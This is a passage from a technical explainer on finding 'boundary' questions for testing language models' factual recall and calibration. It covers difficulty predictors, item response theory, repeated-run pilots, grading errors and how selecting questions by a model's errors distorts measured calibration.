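For example, if a text states birthdays 10,000 times and 2,000 people's birthdays appear only once, about 20% of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. A model that answers these questions has to guess among 365 dates and will nearly always be wrong, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

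The result assumes that the training statements and test questions are independent draws from the same distribution, that the training statements are correct, and that the model's probabilities match those in its training text. The last assumption is roughly true of models before developers train them to follow instructions. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, and a model that declines every unfamiliar question avoids these errors.

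Question writers usually break the second half of the first assumption because they choose obscure subjects on purpose. The share of questions about unseen facts will then be higher than the formula predicts. Copies of the same web page also make the formula less accurate, since a fact from a single source may appear dozens of times.

One-offs, the facts a model has seen once, serve only to estimate how many facts it has never seen. It doesn't follow that the model forgets one-offs or that they make good boundary questions. The estimate can help a writer choose between types of question, since a type with many one-offs, such as the birthdays of minor officials, will produce more questions the model can't know than a type with few, such as national capitals.

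### How plausible the wrong answers are

Frequency and popularity describe the subject, but the question itself also contains clues. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, start from the idea that a question is hard when many wrong answers seem about equally plausible. Their method, Q-DAPS, needs a helper model but no access to the target model. It has four steps:

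1. The helper model receives the question and the correct answer. It lists up to 20 wrong answers and rates the plausibility of each from 0 to 100.
2. The method lowers the ratings of popular answers, because models tend to list these first. A rating *r* becomes *r*(1 − *αv*), where *v* is the answer's popularity on Wikipedia, scaled from 0 to 1, and *α* sets the strength of the correction.
3. It divides each corrected rating by their sum, which turns the ratings into shares *s* that add up to 1.
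4. It calculates the entropy of the shares, −Σ *s* log₂ *s*, and divides it by log₂ of the number of answers. The result is 1 if all the wrong answers are equally plausible and close to 0 if one stands out.

In one of the researchers' examples, the question is who is regarded as the father of modern behaviourism (John B. Watson). The helper model rated B. F. Skinner at 80 and Albert Bandura at 70. Skinner's popularity is 0.89, so with *α* at 0.5 his rating fell to 44.4. Many of the other psychologists on the list were also fairly plausible, and the question scored about 0.92, which marks it as hard.

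Mozafari and colleagues compared Q-DAPS with other predictors on four sets of 2,000 questions, using ten models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the two sets closest to short factual recall: Natural Questions, drawn from Google searches, and TriviaQA, drawn from trivia websites. The first measure splits the questions into an easier and a harder half by predicted difficulty, then divides the difference in the models' average accuracy between the halves by the typical spread between models. Higher is better, and a negative value means that models did worse on the "easier" half. The second measure groups questions by how many of the ten models got them right and correlates that number with the group's average predicted difficulty, so a perfect predictor scores −1.

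| Predictor | Separation, Natural Questions | Separation, TriviaQA | Rank correlation, Natural Questions | Rank correlation, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability (Flesch-Kincaid formula) | −0.42 | −0.27 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Rating by Llama 3.3 70B | 0.03 | 0.46 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| How well a search engine finds the answer | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.45 | −0.51 |
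| How unlikely Llama 3.3 70B finds the correct answer | 0.33 | 0.48 | −0.51 | −0.45 |
| Q-DAPS | 0.94 | 0.75 | −0.96 | −0.88 |

On both sets, the questions that the readability formula rated harder tended to be easier. Page views also predicted difficulty poorly, although they had worked on PopQA. This is probably because PopQA's templates ask for the same kind of fact about many subjects, so popularity is the main thing that varies. In a mixed set, the kind of fact varies too, and a question can ask for an obscure fact about a famous subject, such as the date Einstein started at the patent office. Popularity should therefore be more useful for comparing questions built from the same template.

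Q-DAPS did best by a wide margin, but both measures compare groups of questions. A rank correlation of −0.96 between group averages can occur even when many predictions for single questions are wrong, as can the 0.93 in the OLMo study. The researchers also tuned *α* and the number of wrong answers, which may have favoured their method. The separation also depended on the helper model, falling to 0.39 on Natural Questions and 0.35 on TriviaQA when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B model.

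The entropy formula has two weaknesses for finding boundary questions. It depends only on the relative ratings, so 20 wrong answers rated 5 give the same score as 20 rated 90. It also gives a lower score, meaning an easier question, when one wrong answer is much more plausible than the rest. Four wrong answers rated 85, 5, 5 and 5 give a score of 0.42, while four equal ratings give 1. If the question is where Obama was born and Chicago is by far the most plausible wrong answer, Q-DAPS may score the question as easy, even though a strong competitor can produce a stable error. A writer can partly correct for this by also checking the highest raw rating.

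### Asking models how hard a question is

Asking a strong model to rate a question's difficulty would be simpler, but in the table above, Llama 3.3 70B's ratings predicted other models' errors only modestly well. This is a different task from judging what people find hard, which models do poorly, as an earlier section described. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B had rank correlations of 0.08 and −0.25 on the two sets. The prompt asked for "the difficulty of the question" without saying who would answer it. A prompt that names the target model and says it will answer closed-book might do better, but this comparison didn't test one.

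The target model could also rate its own chances of answering correctly. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave models groups of four exam questions and asked them to sort each group from easiest to hardest for themselves. The models answered the questions in separate sessions. The researchers ranked questions the model got right as easier than those it got wrong, and broke ties by ranking the question with the shorter response as easier.

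Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, where chance is 50%. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others, averaging 68.3% compared with 68.7%.

These figures reflect knowledge less than they seem to. The two groups of models answered 88% and 80% of the questions correctly. If the errors were spread evenly, both answers were right in 64% to 78% of pairs, and in those pairs the correct order depended only on the length of the responses. A model could therefore predict its errors well and still get a mediocre score because it can't predict how much it will write.

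Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to rate their confidence, how much effort a task took and how able they were to do it, among other things. Ratings of effort were usually the best predictor of failure on tasks that require reasoning. On tasks that mainly require retrieving a fact, ratings of ability and confidence were more often the best predictors. Effort is plausibly less useful there because a model can retrieve a wrong name as easily as a right one.

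Most of these ratings came after the model had answered, which is too late to avoid the run. In one experiment, the models considered their chances before answering and could decline. The tasks were hard and came from several fields, so the results don't isolate factual recall. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 32.2% of the tasks it attempted right, and 39.4% when prompted to consider the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly changed, going from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings were somewhat informative about its chances, but it rarely declined.

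Self-ratings have another disadvantage if the test is meant to measure confidence. An evaluator who keeps only the questions that a model rates as uncertain removes those on which it is confidently wrong. It is safer to select questions without relying on the target model's judgement of itself.

### Reading the model's internal state

A model's activations may contain information about its chances of success that its ratings don't reflect. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded them just before the model began its answer and trained a linear predictor, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers, to estimate the model's success rate. They measured the success rates for training by running most models 50 times on each problem and GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, five times.

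On competition mathematics problems, success rates predicted from activations had a rank correlation of 0.64 with measured success rates for two Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A predictor that used only the words in the problem reached 0.47, and one that used only the problem's length reached 0.27. The activations therefore contained information beyond these two features of the text.

The method worked less well when the model did more thinking. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 with little thinking to 0.40 with a lot. The researchers also tried to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. As thinking increased, the share of these answers that were right rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the predictor's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The predictions may get worse because the outcome depends more on reasoning the model hasn't yet done when it finishes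 reading the question.

It may be easier to predict whether a model will recall a single fact, since the model has less to work out. Lugoloobi and colleagues mention earlier research in which a related method did well on factual questions and worse on mathematics, but their own tests didn't include factual questions.

The method requires a model with open weights, because companies don't give outside users the activations of closed models. The evaluator also has to train the predictor on questions that the target model has already answered many times, and train a new predictor for each new target model. This can be worthwhile if the evaluator has 50,000 candidate questions and can run only 2,000 of them, but not if the whole pool contains 1,000.

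### What other models' answers reveal

If many models have already answered a question, their results are evidence of how hard it will be for the next one. Item response theory turns these results into a prediction. The Rasch model, described earlier, gives each question a difficulty. The version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use also gives it a discrimination *a*, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability:

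*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

With *a* = 1, this is the Rasch model, and a predicted chance between 0.2 and 0.8 means that ability and difficulty are less than about 1.4 units apart.

The formula also determines how much information a question gives about a model's ability. A question gives more information when *p* changes more with ability, and less when the outcome varies more by chance. The slope of *p* is *ap*(1 − *p*) and the variance of one answer is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives the information, *a*²*p*(1 − *p*).

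| Ability minus difficulty (*a* = 1) | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.73 or 0.27 | 0.197 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 3 or −3 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.045 |

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. It is 0.20 with 100 perfectly matched questions and 0.31 with 100 questions two units away. Reaching 0.20 with questions two units away would take about 238 of them.

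Discrimination matters even more, because information is proportional to its square. A matched question with *a* = 2 gives 1 unit of information, as much as four matched questions with *a* = 1. But when the question's difficulty is two units away from the model's ability, it gives only 0.07, less than a question with *a* = 1 at the same distance. Very low discrimination can be a warning sign, because Hofmann and colleagues found that many such questions were mislabelled.

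To use these formulas, an evaluator needs an estimate of the target model's ability. Getting one usually requires some answers from the target model, although an older version's ability can serve as a first guess. The guess has to be fairly accurate. If a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the target model's ability is 1, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 62%. If the ability could be anywhere from 0 to 2, the prediction ranges from 38% to 82%.

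### Choosing the next question from the last answer

In an adaptive test, the evaluator doesn't have to guess the model's ability in advance, because each answer improves the estimate. Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, first estimates the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the results of 102 models on a public leaderboard. It then tests a new model by repeating three steps:

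1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Find the unused question with the most information at that ability.
3. Ask the question and record whether the answer is right.

A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. The process stops after a fixed number of questions.

The researchers tried this on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, using saved versions of six models from different stages of training. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the adaptive test's predictions were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for a method that picks a fixed set of representative questions. With 50 questions, the errors were 8.8 and 15.2. Its scores also fluctuated less from one stage of training to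 the next. On MMLU, a large set of examination questions, the adaptive test did better than a random sample 50 times as large.

The method made the rankings more valid by measuring ability instead of plain accuracy, and it reduced the fluctuations by choosing questions adaptively.

These results show that adaptive selection measures overall ability efficiently. Measuring calibration requires a different selection rule, because an adaptive test favours questions with a predicted chance of a correct answer near 50%, while a calibration test needs success rates spread across the boundary band. An evaluator can use the same difficulty estimates to build a calibration test, for example by drawing equal numbers of questions with predicted chances near 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%.

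Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out further drawbacks in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation. Adaptive tests take longer because each question has to wait for the previous answer. Different models also get different questions, which complicates comparisons. Past results can be a poor guide if the new model is much stronger than the models that produced them, which is common with newly released models. A random sample of questions may then do about as well as a carefully chosen one.

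### Why one scale fits factual knowledge imperfectly

Item response theory with a single ability assumes that a more able model is more likely to answer any given question correctly. This is less plausible for factual knowledge than for arithmetic, where a model that can multiply large numbers can usually multiply small ones. A model trained on a lot of French text may know the mayors of small French towns but few Korean novelists, while another may have the opposite strengths.

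Suppose a question set is half chemistry and half football. One model knows 80% of the chemistry and 20% of the football, and another knows the reverse. Both know half the set, so a single scale gives them the same ability. If the questions all have the same estimated difficulty and discrimination, the scale predicts that both models have a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, which is 30 percentage points off in each subject.

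Separate scales for each subject would fix this example, but they need more data. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with one scale per benchmark than with a single scale for all six benchmarks or with a method that gave each model several abilities at once. None of their benchmarks consists of obscure facts, so it is unclear how many scales a set of probes would need.

A predicted chance of 50% is also ambiguous. In most such analyses, each model answers each question once, so the prediction means that about half of the models at that level of ability get the question right. Every model might get it right on half of its runs, or half of the models might always get it right while the others never do. It is a boundary question for each model only in the first case.

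Item response theory can narrow the search by removing questions that almost all comparable models get right or almost all get wrong, but it can't confirm that a question is at the boundary of a particular model's knowledge.

### Combining the predictors

Each predictor has gaps that another may fill. Popularity works best for comparing questions of the same kind, plausible wrong answers help compare different kinds, and other models' results can reveal questions that are unexpectedly easy or hard. An evaluator can combine the predictors, using a small trial on the target model to set the weight of each.

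The first step is to record these features of every candidate question: its topic, its type of answer, the logarithm of its subject's page views, its Q-DAPS score, the highest plausibility rating among its wrong answers, and the share of other models that answered it correctly. For the last feature, half a dozen models from different developers are more useful than several versions of the same model, which probably share many gaps in knowledge.

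Next, the evaluator draws about 200 candidates at random and asks the target model each of them ten times. The evaluator can then fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes, to predict from a question's features whether its success rate falls between 0.2 and 0.8. The regression should not predict the success rate itself, because a prediction of 0.5 may mean that the model always answers half of such questions correctly and never the rest. The predicted probability also needs to be able to peak at middle values of a feature, because questions that every other model gets right and questions that none gets right are both poor candidates. Including the square of each numerical feature is a simple way to allow this.

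The evaluator then applies the regression to the remaining pool and pilots the candidates it rates most likely to be boundary questions. The saving depends on how well the predictors work. Suppose 20% of a large pool are boundary questions and the evaluator wants 300 of them. Without prediction, this takes about 1,500 candidates and 15,000 runs. With prediction, the random trial uses 2,000 runs and finds about 40 boundary questions. If 40% of the selected candidates are boundary questions, finding the other 260 takes 650 candidates and 6,500 runs. The total is 8,500 runs, a saving of 43%. If the selected candidates are no better than the rest of the pool, the evaluator saves no runs but loses little, because the trial runs also count towards the pilot.

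Some of the runs should go to candidates that the regression rejected. A random sample of 100 of these shows how many boundary questions the regression misses and whether they have something in common, such as a single tempting wrong answer or a topic the target model knows unusually well. If they do, the evaluator can set a quota for that type so that the final set doesn't leave out a whole kind of partial knowledge.

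## Checking difficulty by asking the model repeatedly

Predictions of difficulty only narrow the pool. To find out whether a candidate is a boundary question, the evaluator has to put it to the target model repeatedly and count the right answers. This pilot has five steps:

1. Fix the settings: the model version, the wording of the question and its instructions, the temperature and the thinking mode. They should match those of the real test.
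2. Ask each candidate several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. Grade every answer as right, wrong, partly right or declined, and keep its text.
4. Calculate the success rate and an interval around it.
5. Classify the question by where the interval lies.

If the test will ask the model to state its confidence, the pilot should too, because the request may change the answers. Evaluators can't control every setting. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three recent OpenAI models that don't accept a temperature setting, so they fixed the amount of thinking instead. If evaluators can set the temperature, a pilot at 0 will find few boundary questions.

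### What eight or forty runs can show

A success rate from a few runs is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. For *k* right answers in *n* runs, it is

(*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for testing software built on language models, prefers it to the textbook interval, which can be badly off near 0 and 1. After eight wrong answers in a row, for example, the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the model could never be right.

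| Share of right answers | Interval after 8 runs | Interval after 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.32 | 0 to 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.59 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 to 0.78 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

With eight runs, only a score of exactly four gives an interval wholly inside the band from 0.2 to 0.8, and no score gives one wholly outside it. With 40 runs, scores of 13 to 27 give an interval wholly inside the band, and scores of at most 3 or at least 37 give one wholly outside it. The other scores leave some doubt, but the evaluator can usually keep a question whose observed rate is in the band, because a question with a true rate of 0.18 is nearly as useful as one with a true rate of 0.2. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, also used 40 runs per question and a band from 0.2 to 0.8.

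### Spending more runs on doubtful cases

Most clear-cut questions don't need 40 runs. In a two-stage pilot, the evaluator asks the model each candidate question eight times, drops those the model got right every time or wrong every time, and asks the rest another 32 times.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are boundary questions, with success rates spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and the other 800 have rates of 0.02 or 0.98. The first stage drops about 681 of the 800 and only 10 of the 200, leaving 309 questions for the second stage. The whole pilot takes about 17,900 runs instead of 40,000. This reduction matters most when the model thinks at length or the evaluator pilots many models. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of 344,000 short answers from a leading model at about $500, and at that price, making about 22,100 fewer runs saves only about $32.

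The first stage drops 17% of questions at the edges of the band, where the true rate is 0.2 or 0.8, but less than 1% of those at 0.5. A calibration test also needs questions at the edges, so the evaluator can raise the first stage to 12 runs, which cuts the 17% loss to 7%.

A more flexible design is to decide after each batch whether to continue. SafeLLM4SE starts with a minimum number of runs and continues until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Sorting questions takes fewer runs if you stop once the interval lies wholly inside or outside the band, even if the interval is still wide. But checking after every run makes it more likely that you stop on a misleading interval, so it is safer to check only at a few points fixed in advance, such as after 8, 20 and 40 runs.

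Very low success rates take far more attempts to measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with *n* attempts, a success rate below 1/*n* will probably be measured as 0. That study made at least 16,384 attempts at each mathematics problem, then continued until it had 10 correct answers or had made 32,768 attempts. An evaluator looking for rates between 0.2 and 0.8 doesn't need this precision.

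Screening can also help in deciding whether to use a whole collection of questions. Xu and Wu took 30 random questions from each of 11 public collections and asked three models each question ten times. They counted how many questions at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. In GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, three widely used collections, only 7% to 27% of the questions met this criterion, so they chose other collections. They then asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and left the screening answers out of the analysis.

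### Why one wording is not enough

A pilot with one wording measures how well the model answers that wording, which may differ from how well it has learned the fact. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question often changed its grade, even when the average score barely moved.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then repeated the questions with up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five decoding settings. With ten rewordings, at least one condition produced the right answer for 62% of the questions the models had first got wrong. Adding more rewordings changed the result for few questions.

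A single success was enough for a question to count as recovered, and trying many conditions gives a model many chances to guess, so the models didn't necessarily know 62% of those answers firmly. For the median recovered question, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly, and Llama only 13%.

The instructions also affected the results. Without an invitation to admit uncertainty, 36% of the initially wrong answers stayed wrong under every condition, with no expression of doubt. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced this share to 4%, mostly because the models then expressed uncertainty under at least one condition. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the pilot whether the test will invite the model to decline.

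Dividing the 40 runs among four wordings can show whether wording affects the results. If the model is right nine times in ten under two of them and once in ten under the other two, its average is 0.5, but the question isn't a boundary question under any single wording. An evaluator who will test with one fixed wording should drop the question. With only ten runs per wording, two wordings can differ by up to about 45 percentage points through chance alone, so this check detects only large effects.

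*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends at least three wordings per question but advises against repeating each wording, because chance variation evens out over many questions. That works for estimating an average score, but a pilot needs the repeats to estimate how often the model answers each question correctly.

### Encoded facts that a model can't recall

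The study by Calderon and colleagues shows how much the form of a question can matter even when a model has learned the fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. The ten questions fall into three groups:

- Two give the model the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other ends with a question.
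- Four are closed-book. Two ask for the bassist and two reverse the direction by asking for the band, each in a formal and a conversational wording.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the closed-book questions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times at temperature 1, both with and without thinking, giving about 4.5 million answers in total. The researchers call a fact encoded if the model, without thinking, is right more than half the time on at least one of the two questions that include the Wikipedia text. They call it known if the model is right more than half the time on all four closed-book questions.

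The table shows the share of facts in each group for five models. "Recalled" means both encoded and known.

| Model | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 8.9% |
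| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.6% |

The strongest models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking (the range in the study's introduction; its results section gives 26% to 34%). Thinking helped models trained for it recover 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't otherwise recall, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

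The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and recall. A fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded, but four out of four to count as known. If a model passed each question independently with a probability of 90%, 99% of the facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known. Answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller. The definitions don't explain the gain from thinking, because the models answered the same four questions with and without it.

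Popularity had a much larger effect on recall than on encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones.

Without thinking, GPT-5 also recalled fewer of its encoded facts when the question reversed the order of the Wikipedia text (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). Thinking cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for any model, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. Questions in the two directions therefore need separate pilots.

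Results for the formal and conversational wordings, by contrast, did not differ significantly in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with the effects of wording described above, because the tests compared results over the whole set of questions, where gains on some can cancel losses on others.

Calderon and colleagues chose eight runs because they found by resampling that this kept the share of facts above the 50% threshold stable to within half a percentage point. But that share is averaged over 2,150 facts, and eight runs on a single question still leave the wide intervals shown earlier.

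### Piloting with the same thinking mode as the test

If the pilot runs without thinking but the test runs with it, the pilot will mislabel questions. For GPT-5, more than a fifth of the facts would look too hard or uncertain in the pilot, but the model would mostly get them right in the test. You would also discard questions that look hopeless without thinking but fall in the boundary band with it.

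The direction of the error depends on the model. In models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent, which moves questions out of the band towards a success rate of 1. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight tries but less likely to be right nearly every time, so more questions may end up inside the band.

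The amount of thinking is also a setting. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with filler text, longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA Verified, and beyond that the benefit shrank. Real reasoning can also mislead the model, since answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts. An explicit instruction to think step by step can also matter. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without one, and concluded that such models don't reason in the best way for recall by default.

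### Searching for the best wording

Some researchers tried to remove the dependence on wording by having a computer search for the best prompt. The idea dates from models such as BERT, which filled in a missing word in sentences like "Dante was born in ...". People wrote the first prompts by hand, so a wrong answer might only mean the wording was poor.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed a prompt search that raised BERT's accuracy on one collection of facts from 31.1% to 48.6%. They also showed that such gains are hard to interpret, because the search learns from example facts containing patterns that help predict other facts. A simple word-counting program with no language model got 24.6% right by learning, for instance, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. Prompts found by search also drew some correct answers from a network with random parameters. One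 prompt from an earlier search method made BERT answer "bishop" whenever it had to name the position a person held.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Model*, tried to prevent this by keeping the prompt close to the original question. Their method represents each word of the prompt as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers in small steps to make the right answer more probable, while limiting how far the prompt's meaning drifts. It then converts the numbers back into real words. If any version of the prompt produces the answer, they count the fact as something the model knows.

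On one collection, Llama 2 7B answered 34% of the prompts correctly when each fact had a single wording. With several human-written wordings, it answered at least one correctly for 55% of the facts, and the search raised this to 71%. To check whether the search was supplying the answers, the researchers also tried it on false statements, such as that Adobe created IBM Connections. The model gave the false answer 1.3% of the time with the plain prompt, 3.3% with several human-written wordings, and 3.4% with the prompt found by the search. With AutoPrompt, an older search method, the rate was 88%.

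The method is therefore much safer than AutoPrompt, but it still uses the right answer to find the prompt, so the prompt may supply part of that answer. One original prompt was "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", with the answer "indigo". The search changed it to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", which leaves few other answers. Human judges found that only 83% of the prompts for Llama 2 kept their meaning. The other 17% are about as many as the extra facts gained over human-written wordings. The study doesn't show how many of those facts came from prompts whose meaning had changed, but such changes could explain much of the gain. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, had already called it unclear whether optimised prompts add knowledge.

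Prompt search is also a poor way to find boundary questions, because it tests whether any wording can produce the answer. A pilot has to measure how often the wording used in the test produces it. Prompt search also requires access to the model's parameters.

### How grading can create false boundary questions

An intermediate success rate may come from errors by the grader, which is usually another language model. Suppose the target model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and the grader accepts right answers with probability *s* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The measured success rate is then *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If the model always answers correctly (*p* = 1) but the grader accepts only half of the right answers (*s* = 0.5), the measured rate is 0.5.

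To find answers that confuse the grader, the researchers behind *SimpleQA Verified* had it grade each answer ten times at a high temperature, then read those with the most disagreement. They found four recurring patterns:

- **Extra information.** Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950.
- **Approximate numbers.** The answer key gives 200 as the number of stars that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. A model gave three per minute, or 180 per hour.
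- **Claims that the information is missing.** A model couldn't find a Colombian footballer named Juan Guzmán and suggested that his name might be slightly different.
- **Soft refusals.** Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that it was a very long time but the series gives no exact number.

Under the revised instructions, the grader judges only the part of a response that answers the question. A response that lists several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted. In a pilot, a model may name the right person on every run but add an alternative on half of them. The grader then records a success rate of 0.5, which partly reflects how the model phrases its answers.

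The acceptable ranges for numbers, described earlier, also matter in a pilot. Before they were added, the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle because the answer key gave 2,111,578. If a model's answers vary by such small amounts, exact matching can make firm knowledge look like guessing.

Partial answers and refusals should be counted separately. Calderon and colleagues leave both out of the success rate, so a question with one right answer and seven refusals would have a rate of 1, instead of the 0.125 it would have if all eight answers were counted. Such answers made up less than 5% of their data, but they may be concentrated in a few questions.

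High overall agreement between graders doesn't rule out the problem either. Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers in that study. But if grading is unstable for 2% of candidates and 20% are real boundary questions, about one in eleven questions that look like boundary questions may not be.

Grading can also distort comparisons of wordings. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that accuracy varied much less across reworded prompts when a language model graded the answers, and attributed much of the apparent sensitivity to wording to older scoring methods. But *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that model graders add noise too, because they can give different verdicts on an identical prompt.

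A simple check is to list the distinct answers to each question and grade each of them several times. If the same answer gets different grades, a person should decide the grade and apply it to every copy of that answer. The evaluator should then recalculate the success rate before classifying the question.

### Why questions spread out on a retest

Even with perfect grading, questions that score close to 0.5 in a short pilot will have more varied scores when the evaluator asks them again. Suppose a pool contains 100 questions at each success rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the model answers each question eight times, it will get exactly four answers right on about 111 of them. Only 27 of these have a true rate of 0.5. Another 46 have a rate of 0.4 or 0.6, 27 have a rate of 0.3 or 0.7, and about 10 have a rate of 0.2, 0.8 or further from 0.5. They got the same score in the pilot because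 chance raised some scores and lowered others, and it will affect them differently in a second run.

The average can shift too. If most of the pool is hard, more of the questions with a given score got there by good luck than by bad luck, so their rates tend to fall on a retest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When the success rates in a pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the expected rate on a retest is

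(*nr* + *mμ*)/(*n* + *m*)

where *r* is the observed rate in *n* runs, *μ* is the average rate in the pool, and *m* is larger when the pool's rates lie closer together. With *μ* at 0.3 and *m* at 2, questions that scored six out of eight should average 0.66 on a retest, not 0.75. A model that states 66% confidence on them is well calibrated, but would look nine points underconfident to an evaluator who compared its confidence with the pilot rates.

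### Confirming the result with a second run

To correct for this, the evaluator does a second, independent run with the same settings. The first run is used only to choose candidate questions, and the second alone is used to estimate their success rates. In the two-stage pilot above, that means using the 32 later answers and leaving out the first eight, which would bring back some of the luck that got the questions selected.

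The evaluator should fix the rule for keeping a question beforehand, for example between 7 and 25 right answers out of 32. Repeating the run until a question lands in the band would be another way of selecting for luck. Choosing questions by the second run also causes some regression, though much less, because 32 answers leave less room for chance. The final test should therefore compare the model's confidence with the answers it gives in that test. (Keeping questions because a model got them wrong causes a further distortion, which the next section covers.)

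The results for a single question may change a lot between the two runs. At a true rate of 0.5, results from 8 and 32 attempts can differ by up to about 40 percentage points through chance alone. A shift across the whole set that is larger than the formula predicts is more worrying, because the company may have updated the model without notice or the grader may have changed.

A confirmed success rate applies only to the model version tested. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level knowledge questions, Xu and Wu found that average accuracy rose by just 3.8 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the success rate rose reliably, by at least 20 points, on 10.8% of the questions and fell by at least as much on 4.8%. Evaluators should repeat the pilot for each new version, even if its overall score is almost the same.

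## How choosing questions by a model's errors distorts its measured calibration

Evaluators often keep only the questions that models got wrong, because they can't use a test that every model passes to distinguish between models. This selection can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Part of the effect is regression to the mean, which also affects pilots. Collecting fresh answers removes that part, but the rest remains however often the evaluator repeats the test.

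### How a calibrated model can look overconfident

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 80 of them right, so it is calibrated. An evaluator who wants a hard test keeps only the 20 questions it missed. If the model gives the same answers whenever it is asked, it will get all 20 wrong every time it takes this test. It will still state 80% confidence, so it will look overconfident by 80 percentage points.

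The model hasn't changed. It could not identify which 20 of its 100 answers were wrong, but the evaluator used the answer key to choose the questions.

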